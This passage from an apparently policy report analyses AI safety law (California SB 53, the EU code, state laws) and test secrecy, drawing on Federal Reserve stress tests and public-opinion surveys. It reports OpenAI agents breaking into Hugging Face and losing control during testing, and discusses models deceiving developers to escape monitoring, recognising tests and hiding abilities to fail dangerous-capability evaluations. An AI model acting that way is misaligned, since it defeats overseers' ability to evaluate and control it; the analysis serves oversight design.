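Verification has been the weaker part, as the advocacy group ARI predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI pointed out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the California Attorney General's suspicions. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General update the law's main definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In the final version, the state's technology department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

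OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if its behaviour demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

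OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company later asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

On 16 November the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. He also says the company has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.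 OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and says the suit singles out one company for a difficulty every major laboratory has found.

No court has tested these allegations yet. If the figure of 80 is right, the state got it by asking questions, and SB 53's publication duties would not obviously have revealed it.

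### A hypothetical breach

Suppose a large developer publishes a rule that only vetted security firms will get any model that breaks into at least 30% of the company's 40 private test networks. A new model breaks into 14 of the 40, or 35%. With a launch date approaching, managers order a second run that gives the model less time on each network. This time it breaks into 10, or 25%. The company releases the model to everyone and states in its transparency report that the model was below the threshold.

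| Step | With a published threshold | With a secret threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Anyone can read that 30% restricts release | Outsiders know at most that a rule exists |
| Release | A general release conflicts with the first score | The release looks like any other |
| Transparency report | "Below 30%" is a claim that evidence can disprove | "Passed our internal review" is hard to disprove |
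| Detection | An engineer who saw the 35% can recognise the breach | The engineer may not know that 35% matters |
| Investigation | The Attorney General compares the test logs with the rule | The Attorney General must first find the rule |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million for the breach and $1 million for a false statement | Depends on whether the framework contains a promise to enforce |

Detection is the weakest part of enforcement even when the threshold is public. Outsiders can't see the first run, and the company might argue that the second was the real test. Detection therefore depends largely on whether the engineer reports the first run. SB 53 bars a developer from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. A contractor who ran the same test might lack this protection. The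 duty to keep records for five years covers only information redacted from published documents, so it would not necessarily preserve the logs of the first run.

If the engineer came forward, the company could reply that its framework never specified how much time the model should get on each network. A 30% threshold means little if the company can choose the time limit after seeing a score. Keeping the elicitation rules secret could therefore undermine the engineer's report almost as easily as keeping the threshold secret.

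The state's case also depends on how the company hid the threshold. If it published the framework with the number blacked out, the public could not spot the breach, but the Attorney General could demand the unredacted text and pursue the case. If the number appeared only in an internal document that the published framework never mentioned, the state might have no clear promise to enforce. It would have to prove that the company had made a misleading statement, or rely on more general laws.

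Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law does not specify whether each extra day of a forbidden release counts separately. If the court found one breach and one false statement, the company would pay at most $2 million. A developer that loses $1 million for every day a launch slips would lose the same amount from a two-day delay. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected fine is $400,000, which is less than the developer would lose from a ten-hour delay. A company that cared only about the fine would release the model, so the law's deterrent effect has to come largely from bad publicity, other lawsuits and the reactions of the company's staff.

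### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

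The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties. Signing it is optional. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may demonstrate compliance by other means. The chapter on safety and security, one of three in the code, matters most here. The European Commission notes that it is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

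The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. None of the leading Chinese developers was on the list.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to giving the full text of their safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For each model, they also send the office a report setting out the risk assessment, the safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove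 anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public, with explained redactions | Full text to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Test results for a released model | Public summary | Detailed report to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Serious incidents | Confidential report to the state | Report to the AI Office |
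| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (set by the AI Act) |

In the hypothetical breach, the AI Office would have the 30% rule on file before anyone complained. It could ask for both sets of results, or for access to the model to run the test itself. An outsider with only a summary might not know that the company had a 30% rule. Developers are thus more accountable to a regulator under the European system and to everyone else under California's. The two systems can complement each other, because a European journalist can read a framework that a company published to comply with California's rules.

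The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to models and order recalls. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The fines could be far larger than California's, up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

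Outsiders may find it hard to judge how well the system works. The Commission's requests to companies for information can stay private, and a company that fixes a problem after such a request may never appear in a public decision. An absence of fines could therefore mean good compliance, lax enforcement or effective private pressure.

### New York, Illinois and California's next steps

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Both laws use the same 10^26 threshold as California and require safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts have also proposed bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks.

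Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, the first such rule in the United States. In the hypothetical case, an auditor with good access could find the 35% result even if no engineer risked their career to report it. Outsiders would then learn only as much as they could see of the auditor's report.

SB 1047, the stricter bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, originally included audits, but SB 53 left them out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that the laws create a register of auditors and rules on conflicts of interest but do not require developers to commission an audit.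 A company that commissions one may reduce its legal liability.

Two months later, the state published recommendations under which California would set minimum safety standards itself and developers would have to undergo independent testing during training as well as after release. Licensed auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, protect contractors and former employees who blow the whistle, and consider having officials assign auditors to companies. The recommendations still need the legislature's approval.

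### Whether binding frameworks become vaguer

Under SB 53, a developer's liability depends partly on how precisely it words its safety framework. Promising to restrict any model that scores 30% on a test carries much more legal risk than promising "appropriate safeguards" for models of "significant" ability, because a court can more easily tell whether the company kept its promise. The law doesn't reward specific wording, so a careful lawyer would presumably recommend the vaguer promise. If enough companies followed that advice, the public would learn less from binding frameworks than it did from the old voluntary ones.

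A dispute in February 2026 showed how loose wording in a safety framework can help a developer. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and might have broken California's law.

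OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It admitted that it had no definitive test of a model's long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

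The case is good evidence that ambiguity helps a company defend itself. It gives little reason to think the law causes ambiguity, because OpenAI published the disputed framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect, but this does not settle the question either. Anthropic attributed the change to competition and had been relaxing details since 2024.

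Developers have also begun to write separate documents to comply with the law. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mondaq reports that OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework, designed to match the three states' rules, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill. Separate documents allow a company to keep ambitious promises in one and legally safer promises in another, but they can also make it harder for outsiders to tell which promises the state can enforce.

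There is also some evidence against the objection. OpenAI interpreted its Critical threshold cautiously when applying it to Astra in September, even though the law already bound it to its framework. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both the rule and the safety report. A company that wants to weaken its wording must now also justify the change publicly. Finding out whether frameworks have become vaguer overall would require comparing many of them from before and after 2026, and separating the law's effect from the effects of faster models and fiercer competition.

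The European code deals with the problem more directly. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and the AI Office can ask a company what an unclear tier means. California could adopt the same requirement without choosing the thresholds itself. If it also made developers fix the number of attempts and the time limit before a test, the company in the hypothetical case could no longer lower its result from 35% to 25% by giving the model less time.

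## Whether publishing a test lets the tested party game it

A published time limit would have stopped the company in that example from rerunning its test on easier terms. But a developer that knows exactly how a test works can also prepare for it, which is the best technical argument for keeping tests secret. American bank regulators have dealt with the same problem since 2009. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, stress-tests the largest banks every year, and until recently it kept most details of its models secret so that the banks could not game the result.

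### How the Federal Reserve tests banks

A stress test estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession. For the 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026) assumed 10% unemployment, a 30% fall in house prices and a 39% fall in commercial property prices. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes 21 models, sets of formulas that use such a scenario and a bank's data to project its losses and income over nine quarters. The result is the bank's capital ratio, which is its capital as a percentage of its assets, weighted by risk. Capital is roughly the shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first.

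Since 2020 the result has helped determine how much capital each bank must hold. A bank's "stress capital buffer" is the fall from its starting capital ratio to the lowest projected in the test, plus a year of planned dividends. A bank that starts at 12%, falls to 9% and plans dividends worth 0.5% of its risk-weighted assets has a buffer of 3.5%. If those assets come to $1 trillion, each tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 billion of capital, so the bank has a good reason to look for assets on which the models project smaller losses.

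The Federal Reserve has published the results of its bank stress tests since the first one in 2009, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires it to publish at least a summary. It also announces each year's scenario by mid-February. But for years it described the models it uses to project losses only in broad terms. In 2019 it began to release some of their structure, their most important variables and the losses they projected on hypothetical loan portfolios, but it still did not reveal them fully.

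In December 2024, the Federal Reserve announced that it would propose to open up its stress-testing process. Trade groups representing the big banks sued it that month, demanding more transparency and a say in the rules, according to 鲍's report for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. They complained that opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results (Hintze, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, later said she was disappointed that it had taken a lawsuit to get the board to act, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), which is published by one of the plaintiffs.

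The Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 for the proposal in October 2025 and published the stress test models' equations, variables and coefficients with it. American Banker notes that the central bank had been wary of publishing these details because doing so might make the tests less meaningful. The Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing buffers in place until 2027 while it considered comments, so the 2026 test, which all 32 banks passed, did not change any bank's capital requirement. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the board adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, again by 6–1. The public may now comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028, each buffer will be based on the average of two years' results. 鲍 reports that the Federal Reserve expects the reforms to halve the yearly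 swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total.

### The dissent

Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the reforms both times. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would buy riskier assets wherever the published models underestimated the risk. He also expected them to make their balance sheets look safer just before the test and to take out temporary hedges that they could not maintain in a real crisis. He warned that if banks all relied on the same models, they might neglect their own risk management and buy the same assets, creating a "model monoculture". The Federal Reserve could not make the models secret again if publishing them turned out to be a mistake.

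Some of his other objections concern public comment more than publication. Banks will complain about the parts of a model that raise their requirements and keep quiet about the parts that lower them, so answering comments could gradually weaken the test. The process is also slow, and Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, cited the frozen buffers as evidence that the test was already stagnating. These are good points, but a regulator could avoid both problems by publishing its models without promising to consult on each revision.

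Barr calculated that three groups of revised models would have made the banks' projected capital about $115 billion higher in earlier tests. That figure measures the effect of the Federal Reserve's changes to its own models, not the effect of gaming, and the proposal argues that changes to another model would largely offset it. Barr notes that the proposal acknowledges gaming will increase but does not try to estimate its effect on capital.

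The Federal Reserve argues that publishing its models helps banks plan, because they can see how a new line of business will affect their requirements, and lets academics and analysts point out mistakes. Although banks can game a flawed model once it is published, the second benefit may be large, because outsiders can't check a secret model and its errors may go uncorrected for years. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate and confidential models could lead to costly misallocations of banks' resources.

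### The theory of model secrecy

Leitner and Williams (2020) set out this trade-off formally in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, which they believe was the first such analysis. In their setup, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only an estimate from its model. The bank always prefers the risky asset because other people bear part of the cost of a crisis, but society prefers it only if it would hold enough of its value in one. A bank that buys the risky asset passes if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails, it must switch to the safe asset and suffers a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

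If the regulator reveals its estimate first, the bank buys the risky asset whenever it will pass, even when it knows the estimate is too high. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the risk of failing discourages the bank from buying bad assets, but may also discourage it from buying good ones.

The following numbers are invented, but the payoffs follow an example in the paper. An asset costs $100 million and pays $200 million in normal times. There is a 20% chance of a crisis, in which a good asset is worth $80 million and a bad one $20 million. A bank holding either asset in a crisis does $350 million of damage to everyone else. Compared with keeping the $100 million safe, the bank's expected gain in millions of dollars is

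good asset: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 80 − 100 = 76

bad asset: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 20 − 100 = 64.

The expected damage to others is 0.2 × 350 = 70, so society gains 6 from a good asset and loses 6 from a bad one.

Suppose 100 banks each consider such an asset, and half of the assets are good. A hard test passes 40 of the 50 good assets and 10 of the 50 bad ones. If the regulator reveals its estimates, banks buy all 50 assets that will pass, and society gains 40 × 6 − 10 × 6 = $180 million.

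If the test is kept secret, the outcome depends on how much a bank loses by failing. If failing costs $100 million, a bank with a bad asset can expect 0.2 × 64 − 0.8 × 100, a loss of about $67 million, and doesn't buy. A bank with a good asset can expect a gain of about $41 million and buys. Only the 40 good assets pass, and society gains $240 million. But if failing would reduce the bank's market value by $3 billion, even a bank with a good asset can expect to lose more than $500 million, so no bank buys and society gains nothing.

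The regulator can bring the cautious banks back with an easier test, for example one that passes 49 of the good assets and 40 of the bad ones. The banks that would lose $3 billion then buy good assets and still avoid bad ones, while those that would lose only $100 million buy both.

| Policy | Failing costs $100 million | Failing costs $3 billion | Half of the banks of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
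| Hard test, estimates revealed | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Hard test, estimates secret | 240 | 0 | 120 |
| Easy test, estimates secret | 54 | 294 | 174 |

*Gain to society from 100 banks, in millions of dollars.*

When the banks are alike, the regulator can choose a pass mark that suits them all, and keeping the test secret gives the best result. Leitner and Williams prove that this holds generally in their model when the regulator must reveal everything or nothing. When the banks differ a lot and must all face the same pass mark, revealing the test is better, though only slightly in this example. Secrecy also achieves nothing if banks lose little by failing. In the hard test, a bank that would lose less than $16 million by failing would buy the bad asset anyway and hope to pass.

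A regulator can also reveal part of what it knows. For example, it might tell a bank only whether its estimate for an asset is above or below a threshold, and a bank told "below" will usually avoid the asset. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), a summary by the same two economists, recommends combining partial disclosure with a hard test when failing costs a bank little, and using an easy test with no disclosure when failing is expensive. The final version of the paper, *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023), adds that some disclosure can also help when banks have a large appetite for risk.

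In this theory, the regulator commits publicly to its pass mark and disclosure policy before the banks choose, and keeps only its estimate secret. The reasoning could extend to a secret pass mark, since a bank that doesn't know the mark also has to be careful, but then outsiders couldn't tell whether the regulator had kept its commitment. For AI testing, Leitner and Williams therefore offer a good argument for hiding how a tester arrives at a score, but a much weaker one for hiding the score it requires.

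Second, a bank games a test using what it knows about the test, and its incentives are the same whether or not the public knows too. If the White House framework contains anything a developer could exploit, the developers best placed to do so have already heard it at the briefings. Fear of gaming is a reason to keep the classified benchmark from developers, but it can't explain why the public may not read a text that officials went through with OpenAI and Anthropic.

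### What banks have done in practice

The evidence on banks' behaviour is more limited than the theory. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, which suggests that banks reduced mortgage lending because they were uncertain about new mortgage rules. This supports the idea that unclear requirements discourage lending, although the uncertainty was about a rule that regulators were still writing, not a finished model that regulators were hiding. Leitner and Williams also cite studies by Acharya, Berger and Roman and by Cortés and colleagues, which examine how stress tests affect how much banks lend and how they divide credit between safe and risky loans. According to Leitner and Williams, those studies don't discuss the effect of regulatory uncertainty or whether the changes in lending were good for society.

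None of this shows how much banks would game a fully published model, because the Federal Reserve had never fully published one before October 2025. The 2026 test can't settle the question either, because its results didn't affect capital requirements, so banks had little to gain by gaming it. For the same reason, the record shareholder payouts that 鲍 reports after that test are weak evidence of gaming.

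The 2027 test will be more informative. If Barr is right, the tested banks should move into assets on which the published models predict smaller losses than the banks' own models do. Researchers could compare the tested banks' holdings before and after publication with those of banks just under $100 billion in assets, which the test doesn't cover. Until someone does this, the claim that banks will game the models is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.

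### Leaked questions and models that recognise tests

AI developers have already had trouble with public test questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems from open-source projects, whose solutions are available online. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has seen a solution may reproduce it without being able to solve a similar problem. For example, a model that can solve half of all new problems and has memorised the solutions to a fifth of the test will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% instead of 50%.

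Researchers call this contamination, and it makes a model look more capable. That benefits the developer on a programming benchmark, but on a test of dangerous abilities the developer usually wants a low score. Accidental memorisation would then make the model look more dangerous than it is, which would be an error on the side of caution.

A developer could cheat on a test for dangerous capabilities by training the model to fail the specific tasks the developer expects, while leaving the underlying skill intact. Tests of safeguards are easier to game. CAISI keeps its set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests private. If it published them, a developer could teach a model to refuse those 30 and not much else. Leitner and Williams found a similar danger in the Federal Reserve's hypothetical loan portfolios, which banks might copy because they knew how the Fed's model would treat them. Publishing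 a sample question helps readers understand a test, but developers may concentrate their safety work on similar questions.

Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, and may behave better when they do. Publishing the tasks makes this easier, because descriptions of them can end up in later models' training data. A model might then recognise the name of a simulated company, the layout of its files or the wording of the instructions. Keeping the tasks private removes these clues, but a model might still notice that a supposedly busy office network has no staff and no recent email. To prevent that, the testers would have to build a more realistic network.

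Both problems are strong reasons to keep test items private, and reasonable ones to withhold exact prompts and the fine details of a harness. They are weak reasons to withhold which models a test covers, what score triggers a decision or what the decision is. Publishing a limit of 30%, for example, doesn't make a model better at breaking into networks or at recognising a test. A model that did recognise the test could hide its abilities by failing every task, whatever the threshold.

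Developers can still game published criteria. A coverage rule is especially vulnerable if it relies on public exercises. In the invented test, for example, the rule covers any model that solves more than half of a public set of hacking exercises, so a developer could train its model to fail enough of them to avoid being tested. The institute could prevent this by using private exercises for the coverage rule too.

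A developer might also aim for a score just below the 30% threshold. The rule works if the developer does this by making the model worse at hacking, but fails if the model is worse only at the institute's tasks. Fresh private tasks can help tell these cases apart, because a model that really lacks the skill should do about equally badly on them. Hiding the threshold wouldn't help, since a developer that knew the tasks could push the score as low as it liked.

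This sort of gaming would have to be common before secrecy left outsiders better informed. In the earlier example, where one model in five is dangerous, outsiders put the chance that a passing model was dangerous at 12.6%, because they couldn't rule out that the secret test was a formality. Publishing the rules would have to raise the share of dangerous models that pass from 10% to about 52% before a pass was as uninformative as it was under secrecy. The institute should worry well before that point, because every extra dangerous model that passes may reach the public.

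### Private tasks under public rules

The simplest arrangement is to publish the rules and keep the tasks private, as NIST does in its new evaluation programme and CAISI does for parts of its assessments. For the invented hacking test, the institute would publish the 30% threshold, the ten attempts per network and the restriction on release, but not the 40 networks. It would give developers only overall scores, because a list of the networks a model had breached could help them train for the next test. Private tasks can be useful, since DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse relative to Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming tasks than on public science questions, though the difference in subject may explain part of the gap.

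Private tasks can be badly designed without anyone outside noticing. One remedy is to retire and publish some of them each year. If the institute replaced 10 of its 40 networks every year, consecutive tests would still share 30, enough for a rough comparison. After four years, the whole original set would be public.

Publication could show that an old result was wrong. Suppose a model had breached nine of the 40 networks, a score of 22.5%, and outsiders later found that four of the ten retired networks contained a fault that made them impossible to breach. If the other 30 had the same share of faults, only 24 of the 40 were usable. The model would then have breached nine of 24, or 37.5%, which is above the threshold. By then the model might have been on sale for a year, but the institute could fix the remaining networks and test the next model properly.

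Some tasks are too dangerous to release even after retirement. A task based on an unrepaired software flaw may become publishable once the flaw is fixed, but instructions for growing a pathogen stay dangerous. For such material, reviewers with security clearance could read everything and publish a short statement confirming that the tasks match the published description, that officials set the threshold before seeing any scores, and that every developer got the same number of attempts. This would probably suit the NSA's benchmark best, since even an old task might reveal what the agency knows about foreign systems. The public would have to trust the reviewers, so they should not work for a developer or for the office that runs the test. Few people have both the clearance and the expertise to do this.

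These methods work better together. Reviewers can catch faulty tasks before a test, and publishing the tasks once they are retired lets everyone else check whether the reviewers did their job.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Banks can't refuse a stress test. The Dodd-Frank Act requires one every year for bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets, and a 2018 law requires periodic tests for those with between $100 billion and $250 billion. In Leitner and Williams's theory, a bank that fears a secret test gives up a useful investment, whereas an AI developer that fears one can skip the test and release the model anyway. Secrecy in a voluntary scheme may therefore also drive away cautious companies that would have passed.

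The law requires a bank that does badly on its test to hold more capital, but the published order and press accounts of the White House framework name no consequence for a bad result. Secrecy discourages gaming only if the tested party is afraid to fail, as the example of the bank that would lose less than $16 million shows. After the government stopped Fable 5, developers may well fear failure, but only because of what officials might do under other powers. A clearly stated consequence would give them a more predictable reason to take the test seriously.

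The yearly cycle also helps the Federal Reserve because it tests many of the same banks repeatedly, can adjust its models over time, and can eventually compare the models' predictions with losses in a real recession. An AI model may have a successor within months, and the successor may be good at things the old tests never measured. This leaves less time for developers to learn a test's weaknesses and for testers to discover that developers are gaming it.

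The theory also assumes that a bank knows exactly what its asset is worth. AI developers often don't know what a new model can do until someone tests it. It took more than three weeks of further testing for OpenAI to decide that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level. A developer in that position may have an honest reason to want the details of a government test. It could run a similar test during training and find a dangerous ability months before submitting the model, while there was still time to address it.

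## What surveys and experiments show about disclosure and public trust

Critics of the White House framework object to its secrecy partly because they expect it to damage public trust. Londoño, the Cato Institute analyst, argues in Homeland Security Newswire that people support evaluating AI models because a second opinion makes them more comfortable with a developer's claims, and that a secret evaluation cannot reassure them in this way. Researchers can test whether openness reassures people, but most surveys only ask people what they want, and the best-known experiments concern pollution, identity theft and health care.

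### Who people want to do the testing

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank on technology and national security, asked American adults who should test AI systems for safety before release. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. People could evidently choose more than one answer, since these figures total more than 100%. Only 16% would let each company write its own rules. At least a fifth of the sample would therefore let companies do the testing but not set the rules. This is roughly the opposite of current practice, in which developers set the rules in their own frameworks and outside evaluators run tests.

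Polls that force a choice give different results. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulating AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Asked who should set safety standards and judge whether companies meet them, 62% chose the federal government and 24% chose the companies. The question didn't offer independent experts as an option, which would probably have lowered both shares.

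The same poll is one of the few with a question directly about voluntary testing. 22% preferred a scheme in which companies could choose to let the government test their models, while 65% wanted the law to require testing. Trump had signed the order for a voluntary scheme eight days earlier. The questionnaire does not seem to have been updated, because another question described officials as still "considering" an order on safety reviews.

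Party made only a modest difference. More Republicans than Democrats supported government testing in general (65% vs. 56%), but more Democrats supported making it compulsory (70% vs. 62%). Perhaps some Democrats support government testing in principle but don't want the current government to run it.

ARI (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters in May. 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% wanted no standards. ARI campaigns for AI regulation, and some of its wording is likely to increase agreement, such as the statement that "Big Tech" companies should not be allowed to "police themselves", which 82% agreed with. But Gallup also found a preference for outsiders when it asked a more neutral question.

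The survey question closest to disclosure comes from the polling company Verasight, which interviewed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported requiring companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, including 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans. Independent reviews before release also had 89% support.

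This question is about results, which an institute could publish while keeping its threshold secret. People who want the results published would probably also want the public to see the threshold, the coverage rule and the decision that follows, but none of these questions covers those.

### Whom people trust

People can support AI testing without expecting it to be done well. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults, conducted from 13 to 15 May, 67% thought that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. Only 6% were certain that it would. Among Republicans, 52% expected policy to succeed and 47% expected it to fail.

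Many people also distrust AI companies' motives. In the same CBS News poll, 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, although 71% also credited them with trying to advance science and medicine. When Verasight asked about the regulations AI companies had proposed for their industry, 43% thought these were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public.

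During the eighteen days when the export-control directive kept Fable 5 off the market, Verasight also asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Few people are likely to have firm views on a testing framework that hardly anyone has seen, given that more than half of respondents had no opinion about a ban that cut off every user of a well-known product.

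In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, the RAND researchers Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at six or higher. But when asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, people chose "none of the above" more often than any single institution on a list that included the American government, private firms and two kinds of partnership. The partnerships were the most popular of the named options. Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean distrust of everyone on the list.

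Answers about who should oversee AI depend heavily on the options offered. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 28% preferred the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Independent experts were again not an option. The industry's narrow lead probably reflects the alternatives, all of them politicians, more than enthusiasm for self-regulation.

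The 72% that independent experts received in Gallup's survey also may not carry over to specific evaluators such as METR or SecureBio, and no one has shown that it would. Respondents chose "independent experts" in the abstract, rather than a particular organisation with five days to run its tests, a non-disclosure agreement and staff who have friends at the company being tested.

### What a stated preference cannot show

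The 89% support for publishing test results is good evidence that a disclosure rule would be popular, but not that disclosure would make people trust AI models or the officials who review them. Survey respondents give up nothing by supporting disclosure, and some may support it because they expect it to expose companies they already distrust.

Surveys also have trouble separating causes from effects. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen points out in *Linking Transparency, Knowledge and Citizen Trust in Government* that an ordinary survey measures people at only one moment. In Gallup's 2025 survey, for example, 30% of those who wanted to keep AI safety rules even if that slowed development trusted AI to make fair decisions, compared with 56% of those who wanted to develop it as fast as possible. The gap is more likely to exist because people who already distrust AI want rules than because thinking about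 rules makes people distrust AI.

An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to see different information. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike in everything else, so any later difference in trust must come from the information.

### Experiments on open government

One of the most relevant studies, *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013), included three experiments in the Netherlands, with 381 students in total, and three similar ones in South Korea, with 279. The Dutch students read government web pages about local air pollution, and the Korean students read about national efforts to prevent identity theft. They then rated the government organisation's competence, benevolence and honesty on a five-point scale. Control groups gave the same ratings without seeing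 a website.

| What the students saw | Netherlands | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Complete information on how officials reached a decision | No significant effect | Perceived competence fell by 0.93 points |
| A balanced account of a policy's good and bad sides | No significant effect | Perceived competence fell by 0.4 points |
| Clear, timely information on a policy's results | Bad results lowered perceived competence compared with good results, but not compared with no information | A significant overall effect |

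The Korean students' reaction to the decision-making information was large, at nearly a quarter of the scale's range. Openness did not make officials seem more honest or caring in that experiment either, though supporters might expect that benefit most. The Dutch effect in the last row is doubtful because the paper calls the overall Dutch result significant but reports a p-value of 0.158, well above its own cut-off of 0.05.

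Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues explain the difference between the countries mainly by culture. They expected Koreans to react more negatively because Korean society accepts hierarchy more readily and takes a longer view, which makes evidence of officials' limitations more shocking. This may be right, but the experiments also differed in topic and level of government. South Korea had recorded more than a million cases of identity theft in a decade. A student who read in detail how the government was handling it might have good reasons to think less of the government's competence.

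There are other reasons not to apply these numbers directly to AI testing. All the participants were students, and judging by the statistics, the first two Korean comparisons involved only about 50 people each. The control groups read nothing, so the experiments compare informed people with uninformed ones, not people who can read the rules with people who have been told the rules are secret. Anyone who follows the news about the White House framework is in that second group.

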